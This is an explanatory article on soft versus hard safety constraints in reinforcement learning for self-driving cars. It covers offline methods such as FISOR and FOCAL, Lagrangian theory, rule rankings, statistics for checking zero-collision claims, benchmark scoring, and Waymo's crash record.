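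The cost varied oddly across tasks, from a high of about 2.7 per drive on easy roads with sparse traffic to a low of about 0.05 on hard roads with the same traffic. Even the lowest figure is roughly three units of cost over the 60 drives. FISOR's average cost was 0.00 in seven of the 26 tasks, none of which involved driving.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty reaching zero violations in some cases, for two main reasons. The safety check is reliable only in states like those in the recordings, and nothing strictly prevents the policy from reaching other states. The recordings are also limited, so the learned values are only approximate. Both problems are worse for a car because the dangerous situations that matter most are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic.

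Lowering a soft method's cost limit towards zero does not appear to be a dependable way to reach zero violations. Zheng and colleagues tried three cost limits on each of three tasks. Most of the soft methods were very sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a smaller limit led to a higher final cost. This can happen because these methods train the policy, the multiplier and the estimates of reward and cost together, so adjusting one more strongly can destabilise the others.

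Putting the worst-violation value into a Lagrangian method is not enough either. The researchers adapted an earlier method that does this, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, to the same recordings. In MetaDrive its reward was −0.05 and its normalised cost was 0.27, much like CPQ's results, and on the eight robot tasks its cost averaged 17 times the limit. The researchers were comparing it with their own method, FISOR, so the results may understate what the older method can do, but they suggest that FISOR's separate training matters as much as its constraint.

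### A faster successor with a higher driving cost

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) presented FOCAL, which learns the feasible region the same way FISOR does but trains the policy differently.

FISOR's weights are exponential, so overestimating an action's extra reward by 1 makes its weight about 20 times too large, unless the weight reaches a fixed cap. FOCAL instead nudges each imitated action toward higher estimated reward, or toward a lower estimated violation in infeasible states, while keeping it close to the recorded action. On two robot tasks, a version of FOCAL with exponential weights exceeded the cost limit at several points during training, while the standard version stayed below it.

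The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns a random input into an action in one pass. FOCAL narrows the range of random inputs as the car approaches the edge of the feasible region, so the policy's actions become more typical of the recordings. It generates 16 actions, discards those with a positive Q, and picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it picks the action with the lowest Q.

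A single pass is much faster than the several passes a diffusion model needs. On a walking-robot task, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 seconds with FISOR. The difference may matter on a cheap onboard computer, but FISOR's 18 milliseconds per step is still fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on most of the robot tasks, but it did worse on the road. These are the normalised costs in MetaDrive, using the same limit of 5 and again 60 drives per task:

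| Road and traffic | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, sparse | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Easy, medium | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Easy, dense | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Medium, sparse | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Medium, medium | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Medium, dense | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Hard, sparse | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Hard, medium | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Hard, dense | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.70 |

FOCAL's higher cost did not come with a higher average reward, which was 0.35 against FISOR's 0.36. One likely reason for the higher cost is how FOCAL makes the final choice among the 16 actions. FISOR takes the action estimated to be safest, whereas FOCAL takes the most rewarding of those estimated to be safe enough, so an error in Q is more likely to lead to a violation with FOCAL.

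Such mistakes are common. Keswani and colleagues checked how the method had classified the action at every step that came before a violation in the same run. On three robot tasks, it had classified between 12.5 and 25.7 per cent of these actions as feasible. Some of those classifications may have been correct, because a later bad action could have caused the violation. Across five tasks, the method also classified between 9 and 32 per cent of safe steps as infeasible.

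FOCAL's average cost was 0.00 in ten of the 26 tasks, again none of them driving tasks. In one of the ten, a small car moves in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The classification test on that task recorded violations, so a policy with a reported average cost of zero can still commit violations when it is run again. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL gives no guarantee for individual states once it is in use.

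### Emergency swerves on a slippery road

The method that Jiang and colleagues published in June 2026 also learns a feasible region from recordings. These cover more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by five professional test drivers, and about 35 per cent of the recorded trajectories involved a collision.

In this soft constraint, the cost is 0 inside the region and rises to at most 1 outside it. The expected total per drive, with later costs discounted, can be up to 1.0. If a car spends ten steps outside the region before it crashes, the total for that drive is at most 10, so the limit would allow one drive in ten to end that way. The reward includes a separate penalty for collisions, which further discourages them, but neither the constraint nor the penalty requires zero collisions.

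In simulation, the car had to swerve around a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead on a surface with roughly a third of the grip of a dry road, then return to its lane. The researchers tested three versions over ten random seeds:

| Version | No collision | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Learned region, PID multiplier | 100% | 100% |
| Current safety only, PID multiplier | 100% | 70% |
| Learned region, ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% |

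Among the driving tests of these four methods, this is the only one with no collisions. The learned region doesn't explain that result, because the version that checked only the current state avoided the obstacle just as reliably. Looking ahead helped after the obstacle, when the car had to stay on the road and avoid turning too far off course to reach the target. The version without the learned region managed this in only seven runs out of ten. None of the three versions collided, so a count of collisions alone would not have shown this difference.

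The full version then drove a production car at about 54 km/h on a slippery test track with its electronic stability control switched off. Both the policy and a conventional planner avoided the obstacle, but the policy did so more smoothly. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the planner, and its peak rate of turn was less than half the planner's. Jiang and colleagues leave moving obstacles and traffic with several vehicles to future work.

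## Why research has mostly chosen soft constraints

Most researchers train driving policies with soft constraints, even when they want no collisions. They do this for mathematical and practical reasons, and partly out of habit. Several of the reasons are good, but most justify something narrower than a general budget for collisions.

### Solving the problem with a budget of zero

With a budget of zero, each update in the Lagrangian method adds η × E[C], which can't be negative, to the penalty weight for violations. The weight therefore never falls, and it stops rising only if the average violation, E[C], reaches exactly zero.

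It may never get there. Suppose a car waiting to join a main road chooses how boldly to pull out, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Boldness saves time worth x points and causes a collision with probability x². At a price of λ per collision, the policy maximises

x − λx²

The best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which gives a collision probability of 1/(4λ²). With a penalty of λ = 100, this is one in 40,000. If the limit is one collision in 10,000, the penalty can settle at 50. If the limit is zero, the car should never pull out, but every finite penalty leaves the collision probability above zero.

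Proofs about the Lagrangian method usually exclude this problem by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to satisfy the constraint with room to spare. Call that policy's reward R₀ and its slack ζ = d − E[C], where ζ is above zero. Let R₁ be the best reward that any policy can earn within the budget. Under the usual convexity assumptions, there is then a price λ₁ at which no policy's combined score exceeds R₁. The policy with slack scores R₀ + λ₁ζ, so

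λ₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₀)/ζ

The slack therefore sets an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier. In the example with a budget of one in 10,000, the bound is 100 and the multiplier settles at 50. With a budget of zero, slack would require a negative expected cost, but costs are never negative. Slater's condition therefore fails, and this argument no longer gives a bound.

New work still relies on the condition. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a training algorithm, assumes that some policy meets the constraint with nonzero slack, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the condition as a standard assumption. In the guarantee that Liu, Li and Yang (2026) give in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the number of training drives grows with 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the drives.

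One method trains the policy on a budget slightly below the real one, so that errors in estimating the cost don't push the policy over the real budget. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) also tightens the budget and requires the reduction to be smaller than the slack, which is how far below the budget a policy can stay. When the budget is zero collisions, there is no slack, because no policy can have fewer than zero, so the budget can't be tightened this way.

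Both papers describe the result as zero constraint violation, but the phrase means only that the average cost stays within the budget. If the budget is 0.01 collisions per drive, a policy that crashes once every 100 drives has zero violation in this sense.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tried tightening the cost limit below zero on simulated robots in Safety Gym. Both CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither eliminated violations when the limit was zero. No policy can satisfy a negative limit, so CPO ignored reward and only reduced cost. It reached zero violations at a limit of −1, but lost much of its reward. Negative limits made little difference to the Lagrangian method.

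Changing the cost function worked better. He and his colleagues first penalised every step that took the robot closer to the nearest hazard. This nearly eliminated violations under the Lagrangian method and left a satisfactory reward, but it badly reduced CPO's reward. They then automated the search with a program that generated 50 small neural networks, each adding an extra cost, trained policies with each one, and randomly changed the best tenth to produce the next generation. Once trained, policies that used the resulting cost function had no violations in any test environment, and their reward was comparable to that of the ordinary methods. This is encouraging, although avoiding fixed pillars and marked areas is much easier than driving in traffic.

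*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to set a separate penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier, for each starting state. If no policy can meet the limit on expected cost from some state, the weight there grows without bound, so the method treats a weight above some large threshold as a sign that the state is infeasible. A weight of zero suggests that the state is well inside the feasible region, and a positive weight below the threshold suggests that it is on the edge. The limit can still be above zero, however, and the analysis assumes strong duality, meaning that the penalized problem has the same best value as the original one.

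*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies separate Lagrange multipliers to the worst violation on a drive instead of the total cost. The worst violation can be negative, so a policy that keeps well clear of everything satisfies the constraint with a margin, and Slater's condition can hold again. The method also caps the multipliers to stop them diverging. A multiplier at the cap works like a fixed penalty and has the same weaknesses.

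A method can also work without a penalty weight. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the permitted change can go towards increasing reward.

Taking the full reduction every time, as CPO does when it is over a zero budget, can teach the policy to avoid a place instead of behaving safely there. Suppose a car can approach a junction and then either push in or wait, and the best safe policy is to approach and wait. While the car still sometimes pushes in, approaching less often reduces the cost. In a small abstract problem with this structure, Wagner and his colleagues show that once CPO has lowered the probability of approaching, it never raises it again. Their own update, which takes only a fraction of the full reduction, converges to zero cost and the best reward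 available at that cost, provided that a zero-cost policy exists.

That proof covers exact updates in problems with finitely many states and actions, and the practical algorithm only approximates those updates. These finite problems can also be written as linear programs, so strong duality holds whenever a solution exists, even without Slater's condition. The lack of slack makes a zero budget difficult for the usual algorithms, but it doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

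### Learning without knowing the dynamics

A policy that starts with no knowledge of driving may have to break the safety condition to find out which actions are dangerous. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, put a lower bound on these mistakes. They add up the amount by which the cost exceeds a safety threshold at every step of training. They prove that if an algorithm always earns nearly as much as the best safe policy, there is some environment in which its total violation is at least proportional to

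√(S × T)

where S is the number of states and T the number of training steps. Four times as much training then means at least about twice the total violation, although the violation per step can fall.

The proof uses a problem much like choosing between side roads. One road is safe but earns no reward. The others all earn the full reward but are slightly over the safety threshold, except that in some versions of the problem one of them is safe. A learner that always takes the first road never breaks the safety rule, but it earns nothing even when a better safe road exists. Each visit gives only a noisy measurement of how safe a road is, so to look for a better road the learner has to keep trying the others, nearly all of which are unsafe.

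The bound depends on several assumptions. "Nearly as much" means an average shortfall of no more than 1/24 of the maximum reward, so the bound may not apply to an algorithm that accepts a larger loss. The learner must start without knowing which roads are safe. The unsafe roads must also be only barely unsafe, and the proof makes that margin smaller as training gets longer so that it remains hard to detect in the noise.

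Collisions are usually much easier to recognise. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total violation of Xiong and his colleagues' algorithm stays bounded however long training lasts. The algorithm initially treats every action as safe, then rules actions out as it discovers where they can lead. The bound includes a term of S²AH², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a drive. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this term is 100 billion. At ten steps a second, that many unsafe steps would take more than 300 years. The real total could be far lower, but nobody would accept a bound this large as a safety guarantee for training on public roads.

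Wagner and his colleagues let the learner make its mistakes in a simulator and require zero violations only from the finished policy. The lower bound concerns violations during learning, so it doesn't justify accepting collisions afterwards. But the learner also picks up the simulator's errors, so it may still have to make some of its mistakes on the road.

To learn safely from the first step, a learner needs some knowledge in advance. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that the existence of a safe policy is not enough if the learner doesn't know what it is. Earlier work that Liu, Li and Yang build on therefore gives the learner a safe policy and its true cost. For a car, that policy could be staying parked, which teaches it very little about traffic. Zhao and colleagues' survey lists other assumptions behind safety guarantees during training, such as known dynamics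 or an accurate digital copy of the system. It also finds that methods with these guarantees are generally more cautious than methods that guarantee safety only after training, because they can explore fewer states.

Penalties are also popular partly because they can be used without a model of the system. Kushwaha and Biron report that research on safe learning with Lyapunov and barrier functions has moved decisively since 2017 towards methods that need no such model. Without a model or a learned substitute, a method cannot check an action before trying it and has to learn from the penalty afterwards.

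### Collisions the car cannot avoid

Once another driver has made a collision unavoidable, a hard constraint that covers all collisions has no solution.

The problem also arises in ordinary driving. Xiong and his colleagues treat a state as potentially unsafe if every available action has any chance, however small, of eventually leading to a violation. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a swerving lorry will cause an unavoidable collision, every state on that road is potentially unsafe, and zero collision probability is impossible as soon as the car starts driving.

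A positive budget solves this only if it is at least as high as the rate of unavoidable collisions. If that rate is one drive in ten million, no policy can satisfy a budget of one in a hundred million, and the multiplier would rise without limit, just as it does with a budget of zero.

Avoidable collisions can also go unnoticed under a budget, because it counts them together with unavoidable ones. Suppose one collision per million drives is unavoidable, so a designer sets a budget of two. The policy may then cause one avoidable collision per million drives and stay within the budget. On quieter roads, where every collision is avoidable, it may cause two. *Feasible Actor-Critic* makes the related criticism that a limit averaged over all starting states doesn't show which of them are safe.

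The usual answer to unavoidable collisions is to apply the hard constraint only in the feasible region, where a safe action exists. Elsewhere the policy minimises the constraint violation, as FISOR does, or as a safety filter does with a slack variable. The designer must also limit the constraint to reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users, or the feasible region on a public road will be empty. Unavoidable collisions are a reason to include a backup rule, but not to budget for collisions that the car could have avoided.

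### The freezing robot

A hard constraint can also stop a car from getting anywhere. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts everywhere each person might go, finds that the predictions block every path, and stops or rocks back and forth indefinitely.

Suppose people stand at random in a square, one per square metre on average, and each can walk at 1.5 m/s in any direction. Within half a second, each person could reach any point in a circle of 1.8 square metres, and these circles together cover about 83 per cent of the ground. Within one second, they cover more than 99.9 per cent. A robot that must stay out of every circle then has almost nowhere to go, even before allowing for its own width.

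Better predictions of each person's path may not be enough to keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier findings that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody else will go. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so the robot also needs a model of how people will respond to it. *Frozone* (2020) describes a navigation method that steers around places where the robot might get stuck. The method is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and the paper notes that freezing is hard to avoid above a certain density unless people cooperate.

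Cars face the same problem when they merge into dense traffic or turn across a busy crossing. A driver who waits for a gap that no one could close may wait a very long time.

In ordinary driving, the measured loss of progress seems much smaller. Pek and Althoff's verifier would rarely have intervened on the trips they recorded, but they assumed that other road users obey the law. The verifier would presumably have intervened far more often if it had to allow for any oncoming car crossing the centre line.

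Soft constraints can also make a car too cautious, as TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier did in the MetaDrive tests by Hu, Chen and colleagues. A high enough penalty also freezes a robot if it predicts that people could be anywhere in the square. How cautiously a car drives depends heavily on its assumptions about other people. A designer can relax those assumptions and keep the hard constraint, but the guarantee is then weaker.

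### Benchmarks with a cost allowance

Researchers also use soft constraints because the standard tests are built around them. Wagner and his colleagues note that most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a positive cost limit, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Even papers that set out to reduce cost usually report success against such a limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method met its average-cost limit in all six test settings. In several settings on the HASARD benchmark, the method also earned more reward than the human baseline at a lower average cost. These are good results, but they don't show how many individual runs were free of violations.

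A cost limit can discourage researchers from making a policy safer. Suppose a benchmark accepts any policy with a cost of up to 25 and ranks the accepted policies by reward. A policy with a reward of 100 and a cost of 24 would rank above one with a reward of 90 and a cost of 0. A researcher who eliminated the first policy's remaining violations but lost ten points of reward would therefore fall in the ranking.

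Driving researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2022, when *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for comparing safe learning methods on driving tasks, acknowledged that a limit on the average inevitably allows some unsafe drives.

An average gives a stable comparison after relatively few runs and distinguishes between methods that would all fail a test of zero violations. Even FISOR reached an average cost of zero in only a minority of its tasks, and few benchmarks would attract researchers if nearly every entry failed. But a benchmark could easily report the share of drives without a violation alongside the average. Habit seems the weakest reason for preferring soft constraints, and it would be the easiest to fix.

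### The dispute over acceptability

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that soft constraints are widespread in research but call them "unacceptable to safety-critical industrial application". Wagner and colleagues object more narrowly, accepting a positive cost limit for things such as battery use but not for collisions with people. They add that a positive limit conflates what the designer wants with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. For example, a designer may choose a limit of 25 because training works well at that value, but the number then looks like a judgment about safety.

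The best defence of soft constraints is that a hard guarantee holds only inside a model, which people can easily forget when the requirement is "zero" collisions. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways in which such guarantees can fail. Some safety filters replace a curved cost function with a straight-line approximation, and the resulting error can be too large to ignore. Another filter depends on accurate uncertainty estimates from a learned model of the system. By contrast, a limit of one collision per 100,000 drives makes it explicit that collisions will happen, and a regulator can dispute the figure.

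A collision budget also depends on a model, which weakens this defence. A policy that causes one collision per 100,000 drives in a simulator may cause ten in the same number of drives on real roads, just as a policy that causes none in the simulator may cause some. A budget above zero sounds more candid but is no more likely to be accurate. It also reveals the trade-off only if the developer publishes it. The Lagrange multiplier alone reveals very little, because nobody can tell the collision rate from a penalty of 50 per collision without running the policy.

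Critics of soft constraints are right that there is no good reason to allow a quota of collisions that the car can recognise and still avoid. But nobody can reduce the probability of sensor failures and other events outside the model to zero, so the defenders are right about those. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety already makes this distinction.

### Ranking rules by priority

A designer can also rank the car's rules instead of choosing a penalty weight for collisions. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced a formal version of this idea. Each rule has a score for how badly a drive breaks it, and the rulebook specifies which rules take priority. The approach assumes that a car must sometimes break one rule to keep a more important one, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a cyclist.

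*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows how to compare two drives using ranked rules. In one example, the most important rules broken in either drive have the same rank. The worst violation among those rules is 0.1 for one drive and 0.4 for the other, so the first drive is better. Lower-ranked rules would matter only if the two drives were tied. No amount of comfort or punctuality can make up for a worse collision, which is close to Vision Zero's rule against exchange.

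In ordinary driving, the car can often keep all the rules at once. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) describes a planner that ranks collision avoidance first, then keeping to the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time and staying in lane. The paper compares it with an existing way of applying the same ranking in 150 recorded scenarios where keeping the top three rules was known to be possible. Both methods satisfied all five rules in most scenarios, and they tied in 117.

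A strict ranking, taken literally, has the same defect as an infinite penalty. Suppose a car can stay parked with no risk of a collision, drive slowly with a risk of 4 in 10 million, or drive fast with a risk of 30 in 10 million. If avoiding collisions always comes first, the car stays parked forever.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, deals with this by giving each rule a threshold. All risks at or below the threshold count as equally acceptable, and above it only the excess counts:

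excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of one in a million, staying parked and driving slowly both have an excess of zero, so the car uses the next rule to choose between them and drives slowly. It is still not allowed to drive fast, however much time that would save. If the car is already sliding on ice and its safest option has a risk of 5 in a million, the problem still has a solution, because the car takes the option with the smallest excess.

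Wongpiromsarn's method ranks driving rules and lets the designer set a threshold for collision risk. A threshold above zero makes the constraint soft. The designer can also measure risk by the worst possible outcome and set the threshold to zero. The constraint is then hard, with a backup for unavoidable collisions, but the car may be unable to move in a dense crowd. The ranking determines which rule gives way, but someone still has to decide how much collision risk is acceptable and what to assume other people might do.

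The ranking itself can be hard to agree on. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives property safety and animal safety as rules that a designer may leave unranked relative to each other. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm first puts all the rules into a single order, so one of the two must be placed above the other.

Finding the best policy is also difficult. Wongpiromsarn notes that computing the exact set of best policies at each level is generally infeasible with limited computing time. The paper's algorithm instead divides the possible policies into boxes, tests the policy at the centre of each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best one. The policy it returns has a proven limit on how far it can be from the best. This works for policies with a few adjustable numbers, as in the paper's simulated motorway merge. But halving the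 width of every box doubles the number of boxes once for each adjustable number, which makes 16 times as many boxes with four adjustable numbers and about 10³⁰ times as many with 100. The method is therefore not practical for a large neural network.

### When each choice fits

The choice depends mainly on whether some of the cost is tolerable and whether the car can still avoid it. A single car may need most of these constraints at once:

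| Situation | Suitable constraint | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use, tyre wear or passenger discomfort | A budget for the average drive | Some drives may be much worse than the average |
| Early training in a simulator | A penalty or budget, with a cost that rises before contact | The finished policy may still cause collisions |
| A collision that the car can foresee and still avoid | A hard constraint, checked while driving | The guarantee fails if its assumptions do |
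| A collision that has become unavoidable | Minimise the severity | Somebody must decide how to compare injuries |
| Sensor faults and behaviour outside the model | A limit on how often they may cause harm | Rare events are hard to estimate |
| Rules that conflict, such as lane-keeping and avoiding a cyclist | A ranking with a threshold for each rule | Somebody must choose the order and the thresholds |
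| A crowd in which worst-case predictions block every path | A hard constraint that assumes some cooperation, with a speed low enough to prevent serious injury | People may not cooperate, and minor contact remains possible |

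## Checking a claim of zero collisions

Suppose a developer announces that its driving system had zero collisions in testing. The claim can be true without meaning much. The clean record that Liu and colleagues reported in light motorway traffic, for example, covered only 33 minutes of simulated driving. A reader can check a claim like this in five steps:

1. Find out what counted as a collision. Some counts include every contact, some only contacts that caused damage or injury, and some only those that the developer considers its own system's fault.
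2. List the conditions, including the types of road, the speeds, the weather, whether the driving was simulated, and whether a person could take over.
3. Work out how high the true collision rate could be, given the amount of driving.
4. Check that any comparison with human drivers uses the same kinds of collision, the same kinds of road and the same unit.
5. Find out who collected the data, which cases they left out, and whether an outsider could repeat the count.

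### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance of a collision on each drive, and assume that it is the same on every drive and that the drives are independent. The chance of no collisions in n drives is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

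p ≈ 3/n

If a policy has no collisions in n drives, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its collision rate at about 3/n. Each of FISOR's driving tasks uses 60 simulated drives, so the limit is 5 per cent. A policy with no collisions in those drives could therefore still crash on about one drive in 20.

Even this bound is too favourable if the drives are not independent. FISOR's 60 drives came from three training runs, and all the drives by one policy share that policy's faults. As a test of whether the training method reliably produces safe policies, the drives amount to only three trials. With three trials, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the share of training runs that fail.

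Selective reporting also makes the calculation invalid. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a policy on 60 drives each, and every version has a true crash rate of 5 per cent of drives. The chance that at least one version finishes with no collisions is about 61 per cent. If the developer publishes only that version's result, readers will see a record of zero collisions for a policy that crashes on 5 per cent of drives.

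The rule works equally well for miles or hours. The 3 rises to about 4.7 for one collision, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

Small road fleets have the same problem as small simulations. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before it can apply to deploy them. Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor by July 2026, according to Electrek. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers have about 4.06 such collisions per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The table gives the upper bound for each distance, assuming a clean record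 in the first two rows:

| Driving | Collisions | 95% upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| California's minimum for one test phase, 50,000 miles | 0 (assumed) | 60 |
| Tesla's unsupervised driving to July 2026, 380,000 miles | 0 (assumed) | 7.9 |
| Waymo's first million driverless miles | 2 | 6.3 |

All three bounds are above the human rate. A company could complete California's minimum mileage without a collision and have a system that crashes 14 times as often as people do. California also asks for a safety case, which is sensible because the miles alone establish little about safety.

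### The miles needed to test for deaths

Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so measuring their rate takes much more driving. The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure its death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

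*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale. That was right in 2016, but fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's online safety data put its driverless total at 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Its cars now drive millions of miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million soon afterwards.

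The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody has died. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. If that death counts against Waymo, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Most people would say it shouldn't count, since the Waymo was standing still, but then the death rate for human drivers should also leave out deaths they did nothing to cause.

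The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, which is common in vehicle research and makes the statistics more precise. But a release in August 2025 introduced the fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses, and no amount of earlier driving could have revealed it. Strictly speaking, the mileage count should restart with each release. A developer can reasonably carry over some confidence from one release to the next, but only if its tests would catch a new fault.

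### Why simulated results transfer poorly

A simulator can provide millions of miles cheaply, but those miles may be easier than real ones because other simulated road users usually follow a script. A driving system may avoid every collision only because the script matches its own assumptions, as the rule-based driver did in the study by Liu and colleagues. A real driver may wave someone through, hesitate halfway across a junction or look at a phone, and a policy trained among scripted cars has never encountered these behaviors.

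Scripts can also make a simulator too hard. If the other cars replay recorded movements, they follow their old paths even when the automated car is in the way. If the automated car slows slightly earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, even though a driver on a real road would have braked.

Many simulators used for training give the policy the exact position and speed of everything nearby. This removes the kind of misjudgement that preceded both the Tempe crash and the collision with the utility pole in Phoenix. Zero collisions in such a simulator is therefore evidence only that the policy makes good decisions when it has perfect information.

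Rare events are the hardest to cover. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 50,000 km of city driving. In 1,000 simulated drives of 10 km each, the chance of this happening at least once is only about 18 per cent, so most tests of this size would not show how the policy responds.

A developer can avoid this problem by staging the event in simulation. If the policy avoids the child in all of 1,000 staged cases, then by the rule of three its chance of hitting one is at most 0.3 per cent per case. At one such event per 50,000 km, that is at most one such collision in about 17 million km. Random driving of the same length would give a much weaker result, and this is the best argument for simulation. But the result depends on the simulated children running out as real ones do, and it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to stage.

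### How driving benchmarks score collisions

Researchers often compare driving policies on public benchmarks, which combine collisions with other measures into one score. A high score can therefore hide collisions.

The CARLA Leaderboard, a ranking of driving systems in the CARLA simulator, traditionally multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object. A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle scores 60, while a car that stops safely after 55 per cent of the route, perhaps because it can't find a safe gap, scores 55. The scoring can therefore favour a crash over a safe stop, as can a reward with a fixed collision penalty.

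The benchmark nuPlan, which the automated-driving company Motional released in 2021, runs a driving policy through scenes of about 15 seconds based on recorded traffic. Any at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person reduces the score for that scene to zero, and one with an object such as a traffic cone halves it. But the final score is an average over many scenes, so a policy can score well despite several crashes.

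NAVSIM, a later benchmark, uses a similar rule but checks only the next four seconds of each planned path. A planner that avoids at-fault collisions in 98 per cent of these scenes therefore has one such collision for every 200 seconds of simulated driving. The organisers chose difficult scenes, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary roads, but a score of 98 per cent doesn't show that a planner is nearly safe.

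A car with zero at-fault collisions may still have been in other collisions. nuPlan assigns fault based on the vehicles' positions and speeds at impact. The automated car is not at fault if it was stationary, was hit from behind, or was hit on the side while keeping to its lane. It is at fault if it hit something with its front or hit a stationary vehicle.

Suppose a policy has 40 collisions in 1,000 scenes. Replayed cars hit it from behind in 25 of them, and it was stationary in another five. The filter removes these 30, so the collision rate falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The replay probably caused most of the removed collisions, and without a filter, sensible braking would lower a policy's score. But the filter would also remove collisions in which the policy braked hard for no reason, or detected a car drifting into its side and did nothing for three seconds. A collision that is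 not at fault under nuPlan may therefore still be preventable in the sense of Regulation 157. Reports of such a score should give the number of collisions before and after filtering.

### The road record to late 2026

Since 2021, a standing order has required companies that operate automated driving systems in the United States to report their crashes to NHTSA. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, used these reports for the most thorough independent comparison so far. IIHS describes its method in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

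The researchers first removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For example, they counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the crashes were judged reportable. A company that counted every crash could therefore report nearly five times as many as another with the same record.

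Of the crashes that passed, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of these happened with no human supervising. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so its driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less common, and those involving no other vehicle 85 per cent less common.

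The same reports don't allow such a comparison for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. They include 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies. Cruise's 50 crashes might reflect a dangerous car or just a lot of driving. IIHS says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of these services. Requiring every operator to report its miles would be an easy way to improve it.

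Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance. It uses the same federal reports, and the company publishes their identification numbers so that others can repeat the count. These are its rates per million miles to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
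| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

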